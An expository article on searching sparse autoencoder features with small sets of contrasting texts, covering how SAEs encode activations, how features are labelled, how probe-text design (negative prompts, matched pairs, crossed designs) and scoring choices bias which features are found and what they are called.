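# Finding sparse autoencoder features with small sets of contrasting texts, and how the chosen categories bias the labels

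## Sparse autoencoders, features and the search problem

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that represents a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few components, drawn from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Each entry in the dictionary is called a feature. Many features are active on texts with something recognisable in common, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in computer code, which has made SAEs popular in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. But features come without names, and a million of them are too many to inspect by hand. A common shortcut is to write a few texts on a topic and a few that lack it, then see which features are more or less active on one set than the other. A researcher who compares texts about lying with texts about gardening this way will be tempted to call the resulting features "deception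 features". The main difficulty of the method is establishing whether that label is accurate.

### Activations and neurons

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The list is a vector with one dimension per number, often several thousand. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) commonly work on the residual stream, a running vector to which each layer adds a contribution. Part of that contribution comes from neurons, which are single units inside the layer. Each neuron has one activation value per token and adds a fixed vector, multiplied by that value, to the residual stream.

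Neurons were the obvious place to look for concepts, but many seemed to be polysemantic, meaning that they were active on several unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) used this example to explain why its researchers had given up on neurons as the basic unit.

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents each concept as a direction in its activation space and fits in more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. A space of several thousand dimensions has room for a great many such directions, and their small overlaps do little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at once. A single neuron would then lie partly along many directions and be active for all of them. If this is right,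 researchers need to find and study these directions rather than individual neurons.

### How an SAE encodes and decodes

An SAE is an attempt to find them automatically. Its first half, the encoder, takes the model's vector x at one token and computes an activation value for every feature i in the dictionary:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a list of weights that belongs to feature i, the product wᵢ · x measures how far x points along those weights, bᵢ is an offset, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. A feature with the value zero is inactive at that token. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector from the active features:

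x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and c is a constant vector. If only features 12 and 907 are active, with values 3 and 0.5, the rebuilt vector is c + 3d₁₂ + 0.5d₉₀₇.

Training adjusts all these numbers so that the copy is close and the active features are few. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic study that brought SAEs to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, minimised the average of

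‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term is the error of the copy. The right-hand term, the sparsity penalty, increases with feature activity, and λ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise lower it without making the features sparser, by shrinking the activation values and lengthening the directions. Other designs limit the number of active features more directly. A top-k SAE keeps the k largest values at each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the same rule across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more features than others. JumpReLU sets values to zero if they fall below a threshold learned for each feature.

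This objective rewards a good copy with few active parts and makes no reference to human concepts. The hope is that the parts will match whatever the model itself uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial vectors built from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some occurred far more often than others, as happens in real models. Four SAE designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the vectors, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. A good copy is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right parts.

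### Dictionary size and L0

Two numbers describe an SAE for most practical purposes: its dictionary size (the number of features it has) and its L0 (the average number of features active at one token). The company Goodfire trained a widely used SAE on layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's open model, using a large collection of chatbot conversations. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives this SAE's dictionary size as 65,536, and an earlier write-up of the same project, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, gives its L0 as 121. On average, then, fewer than 0.2% of the features are active at a token. A whole text activates many more than 121 features, since different tokens activate different ones.

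Other SAEs look quite different. For an audit of labels, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used SAEs with 16,384 features and an L0 between 10 and 20, on Google's Gemma 3 models. Templeton and colleagues trained three, the largest with about 34 million features, and fewer than 300 were active at an average token in each. (Some 65% of the features in the largest were dead, meaning that they were never active over a sample of ten million tokens.)

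Dictionary size also affects which features there are to find. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in the smallest of their three dictionaries, which had a million entries, and eleven narrower ones instead in the largest, which had 34 million. Yet even the largest had features for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although the model could list them all. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) concludes from experiments with SAEs of different sizes that the choice of size is subjective, and that larger SAEs are unlikely to arrive at one correct set of units. A concept may therefore be spread over a dozen features or have none of its own, so failing to find a feature for it is weak evidence that the model doesn't know the concept.

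### Where labels come from

Training gives each feature an index number and a direction, but no label, meaning a short description in words. The usual way to label a feature is to look at the texts on which it is active and guess what they share. People cannot do this for tens of thousands of features, so they use language models to produce automatic labels. In EleutherAI's method, the labelling model is given a set of short passages with the activating tokens marked, and describes what the marked parts have in common. Jiang and colleagues describe a variant in which the model is given ten random passages that activate the feature and ten that do not, and has to name what is present only in the first ten, for instance "mentions of dogs". EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model at mid-2024 prices, compared with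 about $200,000 for earlier methods.

The label depends on which passages the labelling model is given. Many pipelines use the passages with the strongest activations, and EleutherAI found that these labels are too narrow, because they fit the feature's strongest activations and miss the rest. Labels based on passages sampled from the whole range of activations were more accurate. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is strongly active almost only on the bridge, but weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks and other bridges, which a label based on the top passages would miss.

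For the Llama SAE, 61,521 of the 65,536 features have existing labels. Jiang and colleagues think the rest may lack labels because Goodfire removed many features for harmful content, which matters when searching the dictionary for malice or deceit. In one analysis, they also had a model write new labels for the top 200 features in case the existing labels were bad.

### The search problem

Suppose someone wants to find a model's features related to deception. There are too many features to read them all, and searching the labels for "deception" finds only those the labelling model described with that word. Templeton and colleagues, who had millions of features, called exploring them an open problem.

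A search with contrasting texts starts with categories that the researcher chooses, such as "deception" and "honest statement". The researcher writes or collects a few short probe texts for each category and runs the language model on them, and the SAE's encoder computes the activation of each feature at each token. Pooling then reduces these values to one number per feature and text, such as the maximum over all tokens. Each feature gets a score for how differently it responds to a category and to its contrast set, which is the set of texts the researcher compares that category with. The features with the best scores become candidate features. Each of them needs a label, which may come from the category, a person or a language model, and the label needs to be checked on texts that weren't used in the search.

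This procedure shows directly whether a feature separates the chosen texts, which anyone with the activations can check by counting. But people usually run the search to find out whether the feature represents the category. That depends on how the feature behaves on all the untested texts, so even a perfect score on the original texts can't establish it.

A feature can separate two sets of texts without representing the category that was meant to distinguish them. In *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, Jiang and colleagues took 500 chatbot answers, had a model rewrite them in thirteen tones, and looked for the features whose frequency rose most in each rewritten set. For the "organized" tone, two of the top three features had labels about question-and-answer formats. The third had the label "Qt framework and Q-prefixed technology terms". Presumably the rewritten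 answers contained headings with the letter Q. This feature separated organised answers from the originals, but it seems to have nothing to do with being organised. For "funny", the top feature had a label about the social life of young adults. Most of the results were closer to the intended tone. When GPT-5 rated how well the top five features matched the known tone, with 1 for the same and 0.5 for related, the average was 0.8. But the mismatches were visible only because the features already had labels from elsewhere. If Jiang and colleagues had named the features after the categories, they would have labelled the letter-Q feature "organized tone".

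### SAEs and the return to neurons in 2026

Enthusiasm for SAEs has cooled since 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an overview from September 2026, describes how features that had seemed precise proved vaguer on closer inspection, so that a feature labelled "God" might be active on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. The second experiment by Korznikov and colleagues gives a stronger reason for doubt. They trained SAEs on real models but fixed some of the SAEs' parts at random values, or kept them close to random starting values. These SAEs scored about as well as normal ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 on how well automatic labels fit the features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits to what the model knows. A feature can therefore have a plausible label without being a unit that training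 discovered in the model.

People still build and use SAEs. Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features, lists SAEs for recent open models such as Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. Jiang and colleagues use SAEs to analyse text, where a feature can be a useful tag even if it isn't a true part of the model. They found SAEs two to eight times cheaper than having a language model compare the texts.

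Recent work has challenged the original reason for moving from neurons to SAE features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and much of the field had misread the evidence for superposition. He estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with related offshoots. He interprets even the cat-and-car neuron as having a single job, detecting a V-shaped contour.

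Two more studies appeared in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that written descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model let a judge predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, when the comparison passages were random text. They acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic examined both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the residual stream. They found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases.

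How far this overturns the older view depends largely on what counts as one job for a neuron. Cammarata concedes that his figure changes with that definition and with how many weak activations are included. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. It now seems hard to deny that neurons are more readable than researchers believed in 2023, but how much more readable is much less clear.

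The dispute matters less for feature search than it might appear, because neurons are also numerous and unnamed. Using them avoids training a dictionary, but even GPT-2 XL, a small model by present standards, has 307,200. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons partly by their top-activating passages and automatic descriptions, the same materials that SAE labels come from. As with SAE features, these descriptions can miss what a neuron does. One neuron in their first study adds the token "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but its automatic description does not mention John.

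The choice of texts matters as much as before. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked which prompts and documents Goodfire's results were based on, and wanted to see the same tests on gibberish and malicious prompts. The V-shape neuron described in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* shows how this choice can bias a label. It fires for cats' faces, the fronts of cars and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. A researcher who compared pictures of cats with pictures of dobermanns would have found this neuron and called it a cat neuron, or a car neuron if the pictures had been of cars and snails.

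## Writing the probe texts and choosing what they contrast

### From single prompts to negative prompts

The first clear account of this kind of search is the short section "Searching for Specific Features" in the Claude 3 Sonnet study by Templeton and colleagues. They started with single prompts, giving the model one text about a concept, picking a token in it, and looking at the features with the highest activations there. Automatic labels let them quickly see what each feature might be. This works for something as concrete as the Golden Gate Bridge, but on many prompts the top features had to do with syntax, punctuation or particular words.

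So they moved to sets of prompts and kept only the features active on every prompt in the set. This removes a feature for a word that only one of the texts contains, but not a feature for full stops, which every text has. To remove such features, they added negative prompts, which lack the concept but share the unwanted details, and dropped the features active on them. In one experiment they asked Claude a series of questions about itself and used a question about the weather, in the same format, as the negative prompt. The remaining features related to robots, destructive AI, consciousness and ghosts, among other things. Negative prompts mattered even more with images, because some features were strongly active on almost any picture. For a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge, they used a photograph of Taylor Swift as the negative.

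They mostly used a handful of prompts at a time, and sometimes had Claude write them. The one exception was a search for features of unsafe code, for which they fitted a linear classifier to feature activations on a small dataset of secure and vulnerable programs. In a few cases they also tried working without the SAE, subtracting the model's raw activations on the negative examples from those on the positive ones. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions from the texts that activated them most. This is presumably because a raw difference between a few texts combines everything that differs between them, while an SAE at least splits it into parts that a person can read and discard.

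A high activation doesn't mean that the model relies on a feature. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and switched off each active feature to see how much the answer changed. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect. The feature for the Los Angeles Lakers affected the answer but ranked 70th by activation. They also ranked features by attribution, an estimate of how far each one pushes the model towards one next word rather than another.

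### What cancels and what survives

To compare a category with a contrast set, the researcher takes each feature's average activation on the category's texts and subtracts its average on the contrast set. Features with equal averages cancel out, but any other difference between the two sets of texts remains, whether or not the researcher intended it. If all the angry texts end in exclamation marks and all the calm ones in full stops, a feature for exclamation marks will appear alongside the features for anger, and the researcher won't be able to tell them apart from the numbers alone.

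Filtering is stricter than subtraction. Suppose a feature for strong feeling has an average activation of 6 on the angry texts and 1 on the calm ones. Subtraction gives it a score of 5, but a filter that drops every feature active on any calm text would remove it.

Both methods can remove things the researcher wanted to keep. Templeton and colleagues found some features that were active on a wide variety of prompts in chatbot format. One seemed to matter for Claude's persona as an assistant, because the model answered more like a human when they set the feature to a strongly negative value. That feature was probably active on the weather question too. If so, the weather filter removed it from a list that was supposed to show how the model represents itself. The list shows only how questions about Claude differ from questions about the weather.

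### One category against all the others

With several categories, the simplest design compares each one with the rest. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this for 171 emotions in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They were looking for directions in the model's activations rather than SAE features, but the texts raise the same problems. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, more than 200,000 in all. They then averaged the model's activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across emotions. This removed what the stories had in common, such as being short narratives about a character with feelings, and also the effect of the topics, which were the same for every emotion. Things unrelated to emotion still sometimes affected the results, so they also ran the model on emotionally neutral dialogues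 and removed the main directions in which its activations varied there.

This design needs fewer texts because every category also serves as a contrast for the others. The researcher also doesn't have to choose an opposite. Calm, for example, is only one way of not being angry, so a feature that separates anger from calm might respond to anything unpleasant or agitated. A feature that also separates anger from sadness, boredom and delight is more likely to be about anger.

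The drawback is that the result depends on which other categories are included. The 171 emotions include "furious", "irate" and "enraged", but among so many they hardly shift the average. In a study with just anger, irritation and calm, half of the texts contrasted with anger would express irritation, and a feature for anger in general would lose much of its score. The design also doesn't stop a category from having its own subject matter. If the angry texts are all about neighbours and the others are about holidays, features for fences and parking will look like anger features.

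### Matched pairs

A matched pair controls for much more, because its two texts differ in only one respect. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025), Marks, Rager and colleagues used pairs of sentence openings that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The boy near the teacher" and "The boys near the teacher", and examined how the model chooses between "has" and "have". Such a comparison picks up few incidental features. Because the sentences follow a template, one can also compare them token by token, subject with subject and preposition with preposition. For texts without a common template, Marks and colleagues had to sum over the tokens, which loses the information about position.

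When two texts share an opening, their activations are identical at every token before the first difference and so cancel exactly, because these language models process text from left to right.

Pairs don't have to be this close. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) tested linear probes for harmful advice largely on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one harmful and one harmless. A probe that used only the topic would score no better than chance on these pairs.

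Even a one-word edit can change more than the researcher intends, so a control edit helps. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes 32,000 prompts built from ten templates, 40 subject words and 20 distractor words. Changing the subject requires a different verb, but changing the distractor does not. A feature that responds to both edits may be tracking nouns in general rather than the subject. All the examples have the same number of tokens, with corresponding words at the same positions.

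A control edit doesn't help if the unwanted property always comes with the wanted one. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, searched for features that detect bad grammar. They used pairs from BLiMP, a standard test set, in which a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence differ by one word. They selected the features that were more active on the ungrammatical sentences, then switched them off. If these features detected errors, the model should then assign higher probability to the ungrammatical sentences and about the same probability as before to the grammatical ones. The ungrammatical sentences usually became more probable, but the probability of the grammatical ones usually changed too. Across six models and 13 grammatical phenomena, only one phenomenon in one model passed all their tests. Hardy and Padó conclude that the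 selected features often carry information about general fluency. An ungrammatical sentence is normally also improbable, so separating the two properties would require additional texts that are grammatical but improbable.

### A crossed design for anger

Adding such texts leads to a crossed design, in which the researcher varies the category and some other property independently and writes texts for every combination. Suppose someone is looking for anger features and notices that their angry texts are mostly statements, while their calm ones are mostly questions. Crossing the two properties gives four cells:

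| | Statement | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | You left the gate open again. I'm sick of this. | You left the gate open again. What's wrong with you? |
| Calm | You left the gate open again. It's no trouble. | You left the gate open again. Could you shut it? |

All four texts share the same first sentence, so any difference between them must come from the second. Comparing the two statements, or the two questions, contrasts anger with calm while the form stays fixed. Comparing the two angry texts, or the two calm ones, brings out features for the form. The researcher's original texts allowed only a comparison of angry statements with calm questions, in which emotion and form change together.

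Some invented activation values show what the extra cells are good for:

| Feature | Angry statement | Angry question | Calm statement | Calm question | Anger minus calm, statements | Anger minus calm, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Any question | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Rhetorical question | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Gates | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

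On the diagonal, the feature for questions has a difference of −4, larger in size than the anger feature's 3, so the researcher might well have called it a calm feature. In the crossed design, that difference cancels. The feature for rhetorical questions is harder to exclude because its two differences average 2.5, close to the anger feature's 3. The smaller of the two differences distinguishes these features, since it is 0 for rhetorical questions and 3 for anger.

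Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, applied this rule in an SAE search. They wanted features that show whether Google's Gemma 2 models can recall facts about a person or thing, so they compared known and unknown names of four types: basketball players, films, cities and songs. For each type, they measured how much more often a feature was active on known names than on unknown ones, or the reverse. They chose the features whose smallest difference across the four types was largest, which ruled out features that respond only to basketball. One chosen feature was active on both the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the invented Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers sorted names by the model's own answers, counting a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

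Crossing can also show that a category is the wrong one. Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues in which the human and the AI assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion. They found that the model represents the current speaker's emotion in nearly the same way whether the human or the assistant is speaking, and represents the other speaker's emotion separately. With only one emotion per dialogue, they might have thought they had found the assistant's emotions.

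An experiment with linear probes shows how much an uncrossed design can mislead. Tests usually differ from real users' requests in format, so a probe trained to tell them apart may learn only the format. Several groups had trained such probes and taken their success as a sign that models can detect when they are being tested. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a linear probe on exam-style questions and casual user messages. The probe classified 94.5% of user messages as tests after a language model had rewritten them in exam format. When the training texts included both formats for both categories, the figure fell to 7.2%. This second probe may still not have learned what a test is. All the user messages, rewritten or not, came from one collection, which the probe could have learned to recognise. The casual "test" texts were opening lines from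 a dialogue dataset, which Devbunova calls a proxy.

The anger example has a similar problem, because all its angry texts are also unpleasant and hostile to the listener. Crossing anger with questions doesn't separate these properties from anger. Each further two-way property doubles the number of cells, so crossing anger with four others takes 32. It is more practical to cross anger with one or two likely confounds and vary everything else, such as topic, from text to text. Writing the same four cells about nine more annoyances, like a late train or a lost parcel, brings the total to 40 texts.

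The cells don't have to be equally full, but an empty cell is much worse than one with only a few texts. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Isolation to Entanglement* that no method can separate two concepts that always occur together without further assumptions, but that a couple of exceptions are enough in theory. In their experiments with generated sentences, linear probes identified concepts about equally well until the correlation between two of them in the training texts passed 0.5.

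### Choices in writing the texts

The number of texts each category needs depends partly on how many features would match it by chance. Suppose 1,000 features are each active on a random half of all texts, for reasons unrelated to the category. With three texts on each side, about 16 of these features will be active on all three category texts and on none of the others. With five on each side, about one will. Adding texts quickly reduces these chance matches, but it doesn't remove a confound that is present in every text in the category.

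Covering the different kinds of text in a category matters more than writing many texts of one kind. Checkervarty measured how many examples a linear probe needs to make half of its eventual improvement. For one kind of text, the median was 7 to 11 machine-written examples, whatever the concept. For a mixture of kinds, it was 22 for high-stakes situations but 164 for following instructions. These two figures differ because a probe trained on one kind of high-stakes situation recognised the others almost perfectly, while ignoring an instruction, embellishing a text and refusing without cause have less in common. A linear probe combines thousands of numbers, so the figures don't carry over directly to a search for single features. Still, it seems sensible to list the kinds first and then write several texts for each.

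Texts should be of similar length, because a longer text gives every feature more chances to be active. Devbunova's exam questions had a median length of 248 characters and the user messages 113, so Devbunova selected messages whose lengths followed the same distribution as the questions. Format should match too, including the markers that show whose turn it is in a chat.

Texts in the same category can also share words. If every angry text contains "angry", the search may find a feature for the word. Sofroniew and colleagues told the model not to use the name of the emotion or any direct synonym, and to convey the feeling through actions, dialogue and body language. The resulting stories share gestures instead. Of the five calm stories they print as a sample, three contain the word "steady", and in three the character eats or drinks something. The angry ones feature a torn folder, a torn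 letter and a smashed mug. As a further check, they used templates in which changing only a number, such as how many milligrams of Tylenol someone has taken for back pain, turns a harmless situation into a dangerous one.

The design also includes the choice of which tokens to read activations from. Ferrando and colleagues used the last token of each name, by which point the model has processed the whole name. Sofroniew and colleagues skipped the first 49 tokens of each story, since the emotion might not be apparent yet. Taking the maximum over the whole text avoids this choice but picks up far more incidental features. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, estimate that the maximum yields about 100 times as many active features per prompt as the last token alone.

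### When a language model writes the texts

Most researchers now have a language model write the texts, and the model may write differently for each category. Bricken and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless questions about biology, using machine-written examples. One feature that counted heavily towards "harmless" was active on requests for academic formatting, such as a word count, headings in italics, an abstract or keywords. In three of the machine-written datasets it was active on 10–15% of the texts, most of them harmless, apparently because the model that wrote them had added such requests mainly to harmless questions. When Bricken and colleagues added similar requests to 300 harmful questions, the classifiers labelled almost all of them harmless. A feature search using the machine-written texts would also have made this feature a candidate for "harmless".

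Using one model for both sides doesn't prevent this, because the model writes each category with the habits it associates with that category. Having the model rewrite one text into the other helps, since most of the content stays the same, but rewriting also introduces unintended differences. When Devbunova had a model turn user messages into multiple-choice questions, the model sometimes filled in the answers. These answers hid part of the effect of format, though one might expect them to exaggerate it. The original probe classified 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before Devbunova removed the answers, and 94–95% afterwards. Because it is hard to guess in which direction a confound will shift the result, someone has to read the texts.

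### Written sets and natural corpora

The alternative is to take texts from a large natural corpus, such as web pages or real conversations. A corpus contains kinds of text that nobody would have thought to write as probes, and it can be used to measure how often a feature is active across ordinary text. A feature that is active on all of 20 angry texts and none of 20 calm ones might also be active on a third of all web pages. Ferrando and colleagues therefore discarded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of texts. Sofroniew and colleagues ran their emotion directions over several large corpora and read the passages with the strongest activations.

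But attributes are often correlated in natural texts. Marks and colleagues constructed an extreme case, a dataset for telling professors from nurses in which gender predicted the profession perfectly. More data of this kind can't show whether a feature is about nursing or about women, so they had a person read the features and remove those that seemed irrelevant to the job. A few texts written about male nurses and female professors would have supplied the missing combinations. Natural corpora are also rarely sorted into the categories a researcher cares about, and some categories hardly occur in them.

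It is therefore best to use the two sources together, with written texts to break up the correlations and natural ones to see where else the candidate features are active. Results from one may not hold for the other. When Bricken and colleagues compared ways of pooling, taking the maximum over the text worked best on every machine-written dataset, but taking the last token worked better on the human-written one. They aren't sure why, but suspect that the maximum lets a classifier use more quirks of the machine-written texts.

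## Scoring features and choosing which to keep

Once the researcher has the texts, a short computation produces a ranked list of features. The ranking depends heavily on the score used. If there are only a few texts, some features will appear on the list by chance.

### From tokens to one number per text

The researcher first runs the language model on every text and records its activations at the SAE's layer. Programs usually process several texts at once and pad the shorter ones with meaningless tokens to make them all the same length, so the researcher has to discard the activations at those tokens. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, also leaves out the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text, because the training data of some SAEs did not include them.

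The encoder then turns the vector at each remaining token into feature activations, and pooling combines these across tokens. The order matters because SAEs are trained on activations at single tokens, and the average over a whole text may resemble none of them. Averaging the model's activations first would take only one encoding step, but it can lose features. Suppose a feature has the values −4, −4 and 6 at three tokens before ReLU. ReLU turns these into 0, 0 and 6, with a mean of 2. Averaging first gives −0.67, which ReLU turns into 0. With a plain ReLU encoder, averaging first can lower a feature's value but never raise it. With a top-k encoder, it can also activate features that are not active at any token, because a feature can narrowly miss the top k at every token but reach it in the average.

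A small study of GPT-2, *a black box made less opaque part 1*, shows how these mistakes can hide features. It used short texts in seven categories, including Python code and casual conversation, and looked for features that were strongly active mainly in one category. In early drafts, padding diluted the averages and hid many of these features. Removing the padding revealed at least one such feature for five of the seven categories at layer 6, and encoding before averaging revealed at least one for all seven.

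Pooling usually means taking either the maximum or the mean. In a text of 20 tokens, a feature with an activation of 10 at one token and 0 elsewhere has a maximum of 10 and a mean of 0.5. A feature with an activation of 2 at every token has a maximum and a mean of 2. So the maximum suits concepts that a single word or phrase can express, while the mean suits properties of the whole text, such as its language or tone. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the maximum because it depends less on the length of a text and on how often the same cue occurs. The maximum still depends somewhat on length.

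Karvonen and colleagues tried both on 35 classification tasks and found the mean slightly more accurate. Many of their tasks classified a text by its language, programming language or news topic. These are properties of the whole text, so the result may not hold for other categories.

### Scoring by activity and by differences

Let aᵢ(x) be the pooled activation of feature i on text x. The strictest score is the filter that Templeton and colleagues used with their negative prompts, which keeps feature i only if aᵢ(x) is above zero for every category text and zero for every contrast text. The GPT-2 study used a softer score, the number of category texts with an activation of at least 5.0 minus the number of other texts that reached that threshold. The study calls the threshold somewhat arbitrary.

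The difference of means uses the size of the activations as well:

Δᵢ = mean of aᵢ over the category − mean of aᵢ over the contrast set

Cohen's d divides this difference by the feature's typical variation within each set:

dᵢ = Δᵢ / sᵢ, where sᵢ² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₀ − 1)s₀²] / (n₁ + n₀ − 2)

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of texts in the category and the contrast set, and s₁ and s₀ are the feature's standard deviations in them.

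ROC-AUC, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen category text has a higher activation than a randomly chosen contrast text. To compute it, one pairs every category text with every contrast text and finds the fraction of pairs in which the category text has the higher activation, counting each tie as half a pair. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. AUC depends only on the order of the activations, so multiplying them all by ten doesn't change it.

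The last of these scores, the firing-frequency ratio, does not use the size of the activations. A feature's firing frequency is the share of texts on which it is active, and the ratio divides its frequency in the category by its frequency in the contrast set. Some researchers subtract the two frequencies instead. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) ranks features by the difference in frequency between task prompts and neutral ones and keeps the top 300.

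These scores can disagree completely. Here are invented activations for four features on five category texts and five contrast texts:

| Feature | Category texts | Contrast texts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60, 20, 50, 30, 40 | 50, 10, 40, 20, 30 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| C | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 12, 18 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

They lead to the following scores:

| Feature | Passes the filter | Difference of means | Cohen's d | AUC | Firing-frequency ratio |
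|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 10 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 1 |
| B | yes | 2 | 4.0 | 1.00 | infinite |
| C | no | 9 | 4.6 | 1.00 | 5 |
| D | no | 6 | 1.0 | 0.70 | infinite |

Difference of means ranks feature A first and B last, but every other score ranks A last, and only B passes the filter. A comes first on difference of means because its activations are large on all the texts, so even a modest relative change amounts to 10 units. Features have no common scale, so an unscaled difference favours those with large activations. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) acknowledge this problem with their own method in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They cite a finding by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, that rescaling improved classifiers built on fewer than 32 features but wasn't needed for larger ones. Anyone who plans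 to read the top 20 features should therefore rescale.

Cohen's d has the opposite weakness. A feature that activates at exactly 0.01 on every category text and 0 on every contrast text has no variation within either set, so its d is infinite. Requiring a minimum activation excludes such features.

The firing-frequency ratio cannot distinguish B from D, although D is active on only two of the five category texts. Adding half a text to each count before dividing makes the ratios finite (11 for B, 5 for D and 3.7 for C), but D still ranks above C. This bias toward rare features caused trouble in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), where the top tokens of the twelve features first ranked as most selective occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text, too few for the planned experiments. Ranking by raw firing frequency was no better, because it selected features that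 were always active, all with "the" as their top token.

Standardised scores don't always correct for differences in scale between features. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) corrects for them by rescaling each feature using its own variation across texts. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) instead rescaled differences by their variation across all features, so that they could average two contrasts. This doesn't change the ranking within each contrast, so features with large activations keep their advantage. Averaging the two contrasts did change the ranking, and the feature with the largest raw difference in one of them ranked 15th overall.

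The sign of the score also matters, because without it a researcher can give a feature the opposite of its correct label. Ordinary SAE features cannot have negative activations, so opposites such as male and female need separate features (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025, *AbsTopK*). Kantamneni and colleagues ranked features by the absolute difference, which is reasonable for building a classifier, because a feature that is active only on the contrast set is just as informative. But in their dataset on whether a historical figure was male, the best single feature had the automatic label "references to female individuals". A researcher who named features after the category would have called it a male feature.

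### Weights of a sparse linear probe

All these scores treat each feature separately. A sparse linear probe scores them together, by fitting

log-odds that x belongs to the category = β₀ + Σᵢ βᵢ aᵢ(x)

with a penalty on Σᵢ |βᵢ| that sets most of the weights to zero. The features with the largest remaining weights become candidates.

This produces a short list without much repetition, but the weights are hard to interpret. For example, if a probe can use only features B and C from the table, either one separates the texts perfectly. To raise the log-odds by 6 between an average contrast text and an average category text, B would need a weight of 3 and C a weight of only 0.67. The penalty is much smaller for C, so the probe relies on C and leaves B at zero. A feature may therefore get a weight of zero just because another feature separates the texts equally well and has larger activations.

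After rescaling, *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* keeps the 16 to 256 features with the largest absolute difference of means and fits sparse probes to them. The probe weights are biased and change with the number of features, so the paper ranks each feature by its median position across the fits.

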